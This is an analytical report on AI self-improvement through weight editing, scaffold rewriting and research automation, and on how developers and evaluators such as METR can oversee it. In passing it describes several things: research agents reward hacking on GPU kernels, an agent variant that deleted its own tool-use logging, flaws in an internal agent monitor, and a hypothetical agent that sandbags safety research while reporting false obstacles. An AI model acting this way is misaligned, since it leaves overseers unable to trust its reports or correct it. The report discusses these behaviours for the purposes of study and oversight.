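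None of the three models repaired its damaged copy either. The 9B model's code printed a number showing that the values in the damaged matrix were about eight times as spread out as those in any other, but the model wrote nothing about it.

Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. The repair results support this fairly well, because all four models had the same task and tools. The comparison on undamaged weights is less even. The smaller models always worked with the full limit of 16,384 tokens per answer, and at that limit the 27B model withdrew its edit too. It succeeded only in sessions with a limit of 4,096 tokens, where tests were faster and it could run more of them. Each smaller model also had just one complete session on its own weights. Five of the 27B model's eight later sessions ended in withdrawal, so a single failure is weak evidence that a model cannot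 succeed.

### When a stronger model edits a weaker one

Seventeen days earlier, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) had reported a much larger gain in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve Qwen3.5-0.8B at mathematics without training it. Astra changed 0.016% of the small model's weights, and Qwen's score on MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

The method was similar to the 27B model's. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each pairing a productive text with a looping one, and used the difference in hidden states to find a "loop direction". It then edited parts of two layers to reverse their push along that direction. The small model had far more to gain than the 27B model because 93% of its answers were running out of tokens. The edit cut this to 33%.

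Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, points out that the edit removed an obstacle and did not add mathematical ability, as Takehi and colleagues acknowledge. When Astra tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely loops, its score rose from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. Luck may also have contributed to the Qwen result. Astra had one run at each budget, and with 25 forward passes instead of 50, the MATH-500 score reached only 14.1%.

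Much of Astra's search did not need a language model. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, treated the choice of weights as an optimisation problem in which the edit should push the hidden state away from looping when the model is stuck, barely move it when reasoning is going well, and change as few weights as possible. A standard mathematical method solved this in a couple of runs of about a minute each, while Astra's search had taken about eight hours. The resulting edit changed an eighth as many weights as Astra's and scored 51.7% on MATH-500, against 50.9% for Astra's in the same test. An edit made with a loop direction from a simple repetition detector, instead of from Astra's texts, still scored 47.8%.

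In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) argues that a competent researcher would have made the same edit with the same well-known technique. Goedecke compares direct editing to tweaking a compiled program by hand, and training to recompiling it from changed source code. Tweaking the compiled program can work, but it is rarely better than changing the source code and recompiling.

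This is a fair assessment of the edits so far. Training adjusts billions of weights at once using precise information about each one, whereas an editor with 20 forward passes can test only a few guesses. But a known technique still matters if a model can apply it to itself without supervision. The 27B model chose the layers, direction and strength of its edits, and withdrew most of them when tests did not support them. It acted more like an automated researcher studying a copy of itself than a mind with special access to its own thoughts.

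### The argument for a runaway

The older argument for a runaway depends on that special access. Yudkowsky, whom Lermen quotes, described the turning point as the moment when an AI's "metacognitive level has now collapsed to identity with the AI's object level", meaning that the mind and the process that designs it become the same thing. Lermen compares this to evolution merging with the human brain. Evolution designed the brain, but people have never been able to use their brains to redesign them.

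A model that understood how its weights produce its abilities could redesign the parts of itself that make it good at designing minds. The new version would understand itself at least as well, so it could make further improvements, perhaps larger ones or in less time. It would not have to wait for a training run, new data or more chips. If each redesign made the next at least as productive, improvement would accelerate until it reached a physical limit.

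Current models lack the understanding that this argument starts from. The 27B model could measure a difference between finished and unfinished answers at a certain layer, but could not explain what the layer was doing. Its first guess at the right layers was wrong in both the editing and the repair session. Astra did worse when it had to rely on weights alone. Maier reports that it failed in all four attempts to tell which of two models had learned to flatter its users. It succeeded in all three attempts once it could see some of the models' internal activity on texts it chose, but random guessing would do that one time in eight.

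### Interpretability as the bottleneck

Progress in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, is a reasonable guide to how much self-understanding is possible today. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain models completely by breaking them into understandable components and describing how these interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that over the past year the team has turned towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The reasons include the need to investigate misbehaviour by AI models and a concern that models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so the shift does not in itself show that complete explanations are out of reach. Google DeepMind's team also moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering in 2025, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*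 (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

Partial understanding of how models work is improving. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a preliminary result in *Circuits Updates*, the "J++ lens", which translates activity in a model's middle layers into concepts. For example, if someone asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a tool like this might show "Texas" before the model wrote "Austin". This could help a model find where its reasoning went wrong, but it would not show which weights to change to improve its reasoning in general.

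In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata is much more optimistic and offers the working hypothesis that people can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of weights. Many researchers had believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, partly because a neuron in one image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata attributes that finding to flaws in the model's design and to weak research tools. With ordinary design improvements, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer of such a model became easy to interpret.

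If Cammarata is right, the bottleneck is less severe than much of the field has assumed, and AI systems could ease it further by running many interpretability experiments. But redesigning a model takes more than knowing what each neuron responds to. A programmer can understand every line of a chess program without knowing how to make it play better. Similarly, EURISKO stalled even though its rules were readable.

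Astra could write the weights of game-playing networks by hand when it knew the design it wanted. Its network for a simplified version of Breakout scored 517 points without any training, while the researchers' trained network scored 25. Maier explains that Astra first worked out a strategy, calculating where the ball would land and moving the paddle there, and then translated it into weights. Nobody can yet write down a comparable strategy for doing good research, so being able to write weights by hand is not enough to build a better researcher.

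The last part of the argument, that each new version would be better at making the next, has not been tested. A model that finishes more mathematics problems might be a better editor, because the editor in these experiments was limited to 12,000 tokens per reply and so might also benefit from reaching conclusions sooner. The change might equally make no difference to its editing, and a direct edit could also damage skills that nobody thought to test.

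### What would show compounding

Fan and colleagues ran eight separate sessions on the same job. Each started from the original weights, with the original model as editor, and each submitted edit replaced the previous one instead of building on it. They present the sessions as a model in use whose accuracy "only rises", from 57.2% to 57.8%, 61.3% and then 63.8%. The accuracy rose steadily because the three successful sessions happened to come in order from worst to best. Three edits of different quality would come in that order by chance one time in six.

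A better test would run the sessions in a chain, each starting from the last edited model, and Fan and colleagues suggest further rounds of this kind. Even then, a rising score would not be enough to show that each version was a better editor than the one before. If the original model finished all its unfinished answers and 86% of them were right, its accuracy would rise by almost 29 points. A chain of edits could therefore bring steady gains for several rounds just by getting more answers finished.

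It would be more informative to vary the editor and the weights separately, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine's ablation compared improved agents with a fixed improver:

| Editor | Weights it edits | What the result would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Original | The baseline |
| Original model | Edited | Whether a second edit adds to the first |
| Edited model | Original | Whether the first edit produced a better editor |
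| Edited model | Edited | The complete loop |

Self-improvement compounds only if the edited model makes better edits than the original when both work on the same weights. This advantage would also have to last over several generations, each tested on new problems with enough tokens for the model to finish nearly every answer.

Such an experiment would need many sessions because the results vary widely. With withdrawals counted as zero, the average gain across the eight sessions was 1.4 points, with a standard deviation of about 2.5. If an edited model doubled that average and its results varied as much, researchers would need roughly 50 sessions with each editor to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At about three hours each on a single GPU, the 100 sessions would take about 300 GPU-hours, excluding the final evaluations, which many university laboratories could manage.

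## How the three routes feed one another

Progress on one route can speed up the others. A better scaffold can let an AI research agent run more experiments for the same money, and those experiments may lead to a better model. The new model may then use a scaffold to get results that the old one couldn't.

### AIDE²: a better scaffold for a research agent

The Darwin Gödel Machine improved an agent that fixes software bugs. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to an agent that does AI research. Their system, AIDE², comes from the company Weco AI and has two nested loops.

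In the inner loop, a research agent receives a working program, a score to raise and a fixed budget. The program might train a machine-learning model, solve a scheduling puzzle or run another agent. The research agent edits it repeatedly, watches a public score and finally submits one version, which the system scores on private data. The agent's grade is its average private score over T tasks:

g = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T

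In the outer loop, a second agent reads the code and grades of earlier research agents and rewrites the best agent so far. The system keeps the rewrite only if it earns a higher grade. Since every research agent has the same budget, a higher grade means more progress per dollar. Grading on private data matters because about a quarter of the rejected rewrites had raised the public score.

In an eight-day run without human help, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by the research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. In two more runs, it accepted two and four rewrites. Some of the rise may not reflect better research, because the final agent also repaired a faulty scoring script that had marked every test case as failed whenever one crashed.

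The main changes were to search and memory. The starting agent nearly always built on its highest-scoring program and put its whole history into each prompt. The final agent spread its attempts over five strategies, such as cautious edits and aggressive rewrites, and every five steps it tried a different strategy on the best program so far. It also read a short summary instead of the full history, which made its prompts 7 to 50 times shorter by the end of a run and left money for more attempts.

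Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in the run:

| Agent | ALE-Bench (programming contests) | MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests) | FML-Bench (research code) | WeatherBench 2 (forecasting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1,536 | 0.678 | 15.0% | 0.262 |
| Final agent | 1,790 | 0.722 | 19.9% | 0.793 |
| Human-built agent | 1,511 | 0.708 | 19.6% | 0.404 |

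The final agent clearly beat the starting agent. It also scored far higher than the human-built agent on ALE-Bench, but the differences between those two on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench are small enough to be due to chance. The weather result is striking because nothing in the run involved forecasting, though it comes from only three attempts at a single task.

Reward hacking also fell, although the grade did not measure it. The agents wrote GPU kernels, and a kernel counted as reward hacking if it ran more than 2% faster in isolation but crashed, or lost over half of that gain, inside a real training program. The rate was 55% for the starting agent, 39% for an agent from the middle of the run and 32% for the final one. The human-built agent's rate was also 39%, but with only 38 cases, the difference between it and the final agent is about three cases. The definition also includes kernels that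 are fast in a test but slow in use without any attempt to cheat.

Throughout the main run, Weco's human-built agent made all the edits to the improved agents' code, and the improved agents never took over as editors. Srikanth and colleagues tested that step separately in an "ignition test", running the outer loop three times with the mid-run agent as editor and three times with the human-built one. Final grades averaged 0.780 with the mid-run agent and 0.782 with the human-built agent. The mid-run agent got close to its final grade in about 20 steps, against 40 for the human-built agent, but three runs each are too few to be conclusive. AIDE² is therefore good evidence that a better scaffold makes a research agent more productive, but it doesn't yet provide evidence that the gains compound.

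### AlphaEvolve: faster code for the next model

AlphaEvolve is a coding agent that uses Google's Gemini models to propose programs, scores them automatically and builds on the best. It improves code that Google uses to train Gemini, so it contributes to the models it will later run on.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the agent sped up one important kernel by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Amdahl's law explains the gap between the two figures. If the kernel now takes 1/1.23 of its old time, its original share of the training time was about

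0.01 / (1 − 1/1.23) = 5%

Even a kernel that ran instantly would have saved only about 5% of the training time. A 1% saving on a three-month training run is about a day. Google gets the same model a day earlier, and the saving leads to a better model only if Google spends the saved computing power on more training or more experiments.

AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing power worldwide, which is a lot of hardware but a small boost to research. It sped up a widely used attention kernel by up to 32.5%. Kernel work that had taken experts weeks took days of automated experiments, and this may matter more than the 1% saving because it frees engineers for other work.

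A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the agent as a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips, with one of its circuits built into the silicon. The agent also found better rules for managing cached data in two days, a job that had taken people months. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time, but it reports that the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models. Klarna's code may have had more room for improvement than Google's, which experts had already tuned heavily.

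All of these gains are in how fast computers do a given job. AlphaEvolve does not choose the data, decide which experiments to run or judge the results, and it needs an automatic score for every problem.

### One full circuit

None of these systems completes the circuit from better scaffold to better model and back, but there is some evidence for each step.

A better scaffold makes research agents more productive, as AIDE² shows. Computing power limits the speed of this process, because testing a new agent takes far more of it than writing one does. People still choose the tasks and the scoring rules.

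The agents then run experiments for a new model. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*, reports that Google DeepMind's agents now decide which experiments to run for the next Gemini and manage part of the computing budget. The company has not disclosed how large that part is, so it could be anything from a trial amount to a major share.

Next, the experiments have to yield a better model. Weco's research agent Aiden produced seven of the 47 accepted record entries in an OpenAI contest, according to AI Engineer's *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research* (2026). About 1,000 people competed to train the best language model within tight limits on size and computing power. But the models were tiny, so the methods may not work on leading models. Those also take months to train, however quickly an agent comes up with ideas.

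The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Gemini's development, has called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The term here covers AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug successor systems. He also insists that full recursive self-improvement is far away, according to Faisal.

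Finally, the new model has to make better use of scaffolds. Srikanth and colleagues tested their starting and final scaffolds with stronger models than the one used in the search. On ALE-Bench, the final scaffold helped every model, and the cheap Gemini 3 Flash with the final scaffold (1,858) beat Claude Fable 5 with the starting one (1,796). On MLE-Bench, the final scaffold made no clear difference to Fable 5. A new model can therefore raise the best achievable score while making parts of the old scaffold redundant, so someone has to pay for a new search.

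A rough calculation shows how much a gain can shrink as it passes from one route to the next. Suppose a better scaffold doubles the research work a company gets done. In the simple model that gives research work and computing power for experiments equal importance, discoveries then come √2, or about 1.4, times as fast. If better algorithms account for half of normal progress, overall progress is (1 + 1.4) / 2, or 1.2, times as fast, so twelve months' progress takes ten. The next round is faster still only if the new model helps find another large scaffold gain, which the ignition test could not show.

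### Shortcuts between scaffold and weights

A scaffold can also improve a model's weights directly, without a new research programme. Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, improved the scaffolds of two small Qwen models on travel-planning tasks, with a third model, Kimi K3, writing the edits. They then trained each Qwen model on its own best runs with the improved scaffold. The table gives scores on held-out tasks, where differences below about 0.035 are mostly noise:

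| Model and weights | Original scaffold | Improved scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, original weights | 0.164 | 0.297 |
| 4B, trained weights | 0.290 | 0.379 |
| 9B, original weights | 0.323 | 0.442 |
| 9B, trained weights | 0.454 | 0.449 |

After training, the 9B model did as well with the old scaffold as with the new one, so its weights had absorbed the whole gain. The 4B model absorbed most of it but still did better with the new scaffold.

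This did not work on a web-browsing benchmark, where the useful scaffold change was to show the model two pages of history instead of one. Tian and colleagues conclude that training can absorb scaffold changes that alter what the model writes, but not those that alter what it sees. That seems right, since training cannot supply a page the model never receives. *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026) reports another limit. When a model could read the scaffold's rules throughout reinforcement learning, the knowledge stayed in the scaffold, presumably because the model did not need to memorise it.

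Changing a model's weights can also lead to better scaffolds. *Evo²* (2026) trains one model to write and revise scaffold edits for a separate coding model.

### Do the borders hold?

Some critics think the line between scaffold improvement and research automation is arbitrary, because both need computing power, good ideas and time for testing. AIDE² supports this view, since it belongs to both routes and Srikanth and colleagues name cost and access to computing power as limits on testing it.

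The best reply is that the constraints differ enormously in size. AIDE² tried a new agent about every two hours, so at that rate it could run over 1,000 trials during a three-month training run. Scaffold changes are also easier to undo. But these are differences of degree, and they shrink when the training run is small. The border is firmer if it depends on whether the agent's own scaffold or the process that produces its successor changes.

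A model that writes its own training data, as in SEAL, fits two routes, because preparing data is ordinary research work but the result changes the model's own weights. Systems such as *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving*, in which one model learns both to solve tasks and to edit its scaffold, also fit two routes. This overlap is harmless if the routes classify changes instead of whole systems, since one system can make several kinds of change.

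When a model is trained on data it wrote, someone has to decide whether the result is the same model or a successor. This can be awkward, as in STaR, which restarts each round from the original weights, so the model that wrote the data never gets updated. A practical test is whether people review the data and decide on the training run. If they do, the process works like research automation, with all its delays. If the loop runs unattended, it is better to treat it as weight self-modification.

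The objection from complexity is that a system that improves itself by adding patches, tools and workarounds may become so hard to change that each improvement takes more work than the last. Srikanth and colleagues admit that their final agent is difficult to interpret and that they don't know which parts matter. One of its rules, meant to avoid picking programs with lucky scores, never changed a choice in the held-out runs.

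But self-improvement can also make an agent simpler. The final agent's prompts were much shorter than the original's, and the fixed budget discouraged expensive additions. AIDE² repeatedly tried combining several answers by vote but never kept the idea, because the extra model calls left less money for further search. Training can remove complexity too, as when the 9B model no longer needed its improved scaffold. However, a budget does not remove useless code that costs nothing to run, and such code could make later edits harder. Five of the seven accepted rewrites came in the first half of the run. Growing complexity could explain the slowdown, but so could a shortage of easy improvements. Simplifying the agent halfway through a run and checking whether progress picks up could separate the two explanations.

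### When two categories work better

The three-way division is most useful for deciding what to monitor. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues recommend that auditors track scaffold changes as well as weights. An auditor who does so could still miss automated research, because an agent can help build a stronger successor without any change to its own weights or scaffold.

An engineer fixing a failing agent only needs to distinguish between the scaffold and the weights. Tian and colleagues found that scaffold changes mainly stopped their models from looping or running out of steps, while improving plans that were complete but poor required training. In the 9B model, training reduced such plans from about a quarter of all runs to one in twenty.

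Forecasting runaway self-improvement requires a different distinction, close to Lermen's, between improvement by trial and error and deliberate redesign. AIDE², AlphaEvolve, SEAL and the direct weight edits all use trial and error, whichever part of the system they change. Each depends on testing candidate changes, so the cost and speed of testing limit them all. A system could escape that limit only if it could predict which changes would work without trying most of them.

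## What developers and outsiders can observe on each route

Trial and error leaves records such as edited files, test scores and experiment logs. How much these records help with oversight depends on who keeps them, how soon anyone looks at them, and whether a reader can tell from them what a change will do.

| Route | Record of a change | Who holds it | How soon someone could notice | Whether the record reveals the effect |
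|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold improvement | Edited code, instructions and memory files | Whoever runs the agent, sometimes a single user | Seconds for the holder, possibly never for anyone else | Partly: people can read the code but have to test how well it performs |
| Research automation | Code, experiment logs, internal scores and eventually a new model | The AI company | Staff see each result at once, while outsiders often wait months | Poorly: other causes can also speed up progress |
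| Weight self-modification | New values in a checkpoint, and sometimes the training text | Whoever stores the weights | Seconds for the holder, if they compare files | Hardly at all: someone has to test the model's behaviour |

### Scaffold changes

A scaffold edit is text, so a standard comparison tool can list every added and deleted line. Reading those lines sometimes reveals problems that don't show up in a score. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine variant with the perfect hallucination score had deleted the code that logged its tool use. A reviewer could have caught this without running the agent.

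Reading an agent's code is much less reliable for predicting its performance. ELITE chose its changes by inspecting code, and in one run two of its five accepted updates made the agent worse. Weco's researchers could read every line of AIDE²'s final agent but did not know which parts mattered.

Whoever runs the agent holds the record of changes to its scaffold. A company that sells access to a model over the internet receives the text its customers send, but not the code on their computers that decides what to send and what to do with the reply. If someone runs an open model on their own hardware, nobody else sees even the text. A private scaffold could therefore improve for months without outsiders noticing.

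Outside evaluators test a model with a scaffold of their own choosing. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR tries the model on a small set of tasks, picks a suitable scaffold, fixes spurious failures, and then runs six attempts at each task in a larger set. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking. The whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks. AIDE² tried a new research agent about every two hours, so it could try 84 to 168 agents in one to two weeks. It would keep only a few, but even one improved agent could make the evaluation out of date.

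A scaffold can also change during the evaluation. If the scaffold is logged only at the start of a run, the log won't include a tool that the agent writes in the second hour, even if the agent succeeds in the third hour because of that tool. The evaluator would then credit the result to the original scaffold. Saving the agent's files after every step would solve this but make the logs much larger.

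Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues point out that an auditor who checks only whether the model has changed will catch training but miss scaffold rewrites. Tracking scaffold changes produces false alarms, because many edits will turn out to be unimportant. In their derivation, an agent can sustain its rate of improvement only if the set of solutions it can reach keeps growing, but this growth does not guarantee sustained improvement. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the choice among three scaffolds explained only 0.3% of the variation in success, yet a rewritten scaffold more than doubled a small model's single-attempt score on LawBench. An auditor would have to run tests to tell which edits matter.

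### Weight changes

Anyone who has a model's weight files can easily tell whether the weights have changed. A program can calculate a short fingerprint, called a hash, from a checkpoint, and changing even one weight gives a different hash. Comparing the old and new files then shows which weights changed and by how much.

Comparing a model's weights before and after an edit shows which numbers changed, but not what the change does. When GPT-6 Astra edited a model with 0.8 billion weights, it altered 0.016% of them. A comparison would list about 130,000 new numbers, but nothing in the list would indicate that the edit stops the model from repeating itself. In two of its sessions, Qwen3.5-27B raised the same setting in different numbers of layers. Anyone comparing the files could spot both patterns, but couldn't tell that one edit would help far more than the other. When Astra had only the weights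 of two models, it could not tell which had learned to flatter its users.

A model that writes its own training data leaves that data as a second record, which people can read. A reviewer could, for instance, look for false statements in SEAL's lists of implications. But the reviewer can't tell from a list of true statements about a new passage which older passages the model will start to forget.

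Developers therefore have to test the model's behaviour, and what they learn depends on what they measure. In the experiment where a model trained on its own majority votes, the reward rose sharply while accuracy on new problems collapsed. Developers who tracked only the reward would have thought training was going well.

Outsiders can compare the weight files of open models, but they usually see only the outputs of closed models. Some systems update their weights for a single session and then discard the update, which leaves no file to compare unless the developer saves one.

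The post *Introspective RSI vs Extrospective RSI* argues that when AI systems improve other AI systems, people can check the results by established means such as peer review, but that there are no good methods for verifying improvements a model makes to its own thinking. Direct weight editing has so far been easier to follow than this suggests. The 27B model worked in an ordinary Python session, and in the repair experiment the researchers checked all the code it had run. They had a complete record of how the model made its edits, but it did not explain why the edits worked.

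### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Automated research leaves a much larger record, but nearly all of it stays inside the company. Outsiders can test the models they get access to and read what the company chooses to publish.

Outside testing has become less informative as models improve. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model made poor choices on a more open-ended task. In September, METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 mainly using information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few of its own tests over ten business days.

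A company's own evidence needs checking too. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report drew on internal research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey, none of which Anthropic published in full. When METR reviewed the original report, it found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of evidence outside the report.

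METR had much closer access for the longer assessment, which put Anthropic's pace at about twice its earlier rate. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time METR employees. Bot Mutiny reports that the team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal figures on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR's own description, quoted by Mowshowitz, also lists measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, as well as forecasts for a future model.

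This access had limits. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself, according to Brinsa. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so outsiders still don't know the split.

### What Anthropic redacted

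Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published assessment, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The missing material included important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

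Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could accelerate other AI developers. This is plausible, since competitors could use an explanation of how a company sped up its research to speed up their own. But the same reasoning will apply to almost any future assessment, because the evidence that best explains an acceleration is usually what competitors most want.

Readers can examine the trend in Anthropic's benchmark scores, but not METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, which Cotra notes were redacted. The result is evidence of research automation, rather than ordinary growth, only if that attribution is correct. Even full publication might not have settled the question. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain.

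In *An update on independent evaluators*, published during the assessment, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". The company wants evaluators to hold no equity in it and not to depend on it financially. METR took no payment for the assessment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also needs the company's permission to see anything, a dependence that is harder to remove. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

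METR's access also showed how much a public summary can leave out. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the company's private report put the central estimate just below two, and the company considered a factor above two plausible. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

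METR published that judgement 16 weeks after the date it concerned. If progress is now twice as fast, 16 weeks produces roughly as much progress as 32 weeks used to.

### Why unreleased models matter

An outsider who follows only public releases sees each advance late. A constant delay doesn't change the measured pace, but a growing delay makes progress look slower than it is, and a shrinking one makes it look faster. Suppose a company's best internal model improves by 2 points a month, and the delay before release grows from one month to four over a year. The internal models gain 24 points that year, but the public models gain only nine months' worth, or 18 points, so the pace looks a quarter slower than it is.

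At Anthropic, adding unreleased models slightly raised the estimated acceleration and weakened the case for a single jump with Claude Mythos. But not all the unreleased models were far ahead of public ones. dprkay noticed that two have the same dates on METR's graph as public models and differ from them by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. dprkay thinks each is a different version of the same underlying model as its public counterpart.

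Testing a public model can also understate what the company can do with it. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, estimates very roughly that AI companies run their models with 10,000 times as much computing power as outside users do. A company could therefore get far more research done with the same weights.

Developers can also miss some of what happens inside their own companies. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and found vulnerabilities in it. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected production, but METR has not verified this.

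### Tests that capable models outgrow

Even an evaluator with full access needs a test that the model does not find too easy. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an agent is expected to complete half the time, where length means how long a skilled person takes. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to an agent's results. One way to write the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

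Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the agent's time horizon and *b* is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is four hours and *b* is 1, the agent has a 50% chance of completing a four-hour task and a 27% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

The method works well while the agent fails a reasonable share of the tasks. But if it solves 95% of the longest ones, which take a person 16 hours, the horizon lies beyond the data and the estimate depends on *b*. If *b* is 1, the horizon is about 120 hours, and if *b* is 0.5, it is about 950. When the agent also solves nearly all the shorter tasks, its results provide very little information about *b*, so the evaluator can't tell which estimate is right. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

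Equal ratios between time horizons also don't always mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take a person between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

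In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's measurements with more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage, some abilities were still improving exponentially. The models were weaker at work that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

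Models are improving at this kind of work, though. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Evaluators can extend the scale for programming by adding harder tasks of the same kind, but judging an evaluation design takes an expert's time, and experts may disagree. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers, expects that trends on tasks like evaluation design will remain hard to establish.

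Companies can also measure their models on their own staff's work. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on real tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared such internal data with time horizons inferred from benchmark scores, at an 80% success rate. The inferred horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's.

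Part of the gap probably comes from the design of METR's tasks. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead. The people whose times set the human baseline also had little background knowledge of each task. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, so an employee who knows the project would often be faster. These differences make benchmark horizons a poor guide to how long an agent can work on a company's research without help, though the improvement on well-specified tasks may still be real.

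### If a research agent holds back

All these measurements assume that a model is trying to do well. A research agent might instead do worse work on some kinds of task without saying so, and its score would then understate its ability. For example, an agent might complete 40 of 100 coding tasks when told they are research to make models more capable, but only 25 when told the same tasks are safety research.

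An evaluator who used only the safety version would underestimate what this agent could do by more than a third. Comparing the two totals would show a gap of 15 tasks, but not which tasks they were. They would be hard to pick out because the agent would have failed anyway on most of the 75 tasks it left unfinished under the safety description.

An open refusal would be easy to spot, but a log in which an agent tries something, reports an obstacle and gives up is harder to judge because it looks much the same whether or not the obstacle is real.

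Such a gap would be a problem for a company that relied on its agents to study the safety of their successors. AI would speed up capabilities research more than safety research, and the company could not tell this from the agents' own reports.

If the gap appeared during training, comparing the weights before and after would show only that billions of numbers had changed. Evaluators could measure the gap by running the same tasks under both descriptions, but they would know which two descriptions to compare only if they already suspected that the description mattered.

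## Which safety rules cover each route

A safety rule can require excellent tests and still miss a dangerous change if nobody has to run the tests again. A re-assessment trigger is an event after which the tests must be repeated. Existing rules mostly use five triggers, none of which suits all three routes: the computing power used in training, the end of a training run, a release, internal use, and a measured speed-up in AI progress.

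### Company thresholds

AI companies wrote the most detailed rules themselves, as voluntary frameworks, and each company judges whether it has reached its own thresholds.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still current in early December. Either of two conditions meets its threshold for automated research. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", meaning that AI capabilities improve at least twice as fast as Anthropic would otherwise expect, and twice as fast as they ever did over three or more model generations without much help from AI.

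Doubling the pace of progress squares the yearly gain. Suppose computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. At twice the pace, a company makes two years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If computing power still only triples, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient in that year.

Automation must also plausibly have caused much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to steepen further. In July, Anthropic decided that the threshold is not crossed if progress would have slowed without AI and AI merely keeps it at the old pace, even if AI now does most of the work. This fits the aim of detecting runaway improvement, but a company could depend almost entirely on automated research without crossing the threshold. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

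For models past the threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans systematic alignment tests and ambitious security projects. Its recommendations for the industry go further and include controls that even a chief executive could not bypass. Anthropic does not promise to follow these recommendations if other developers don't, because it thinks the least careful developers would set the pace if careful ones paused. If it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it does promise to delay development as needed for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.

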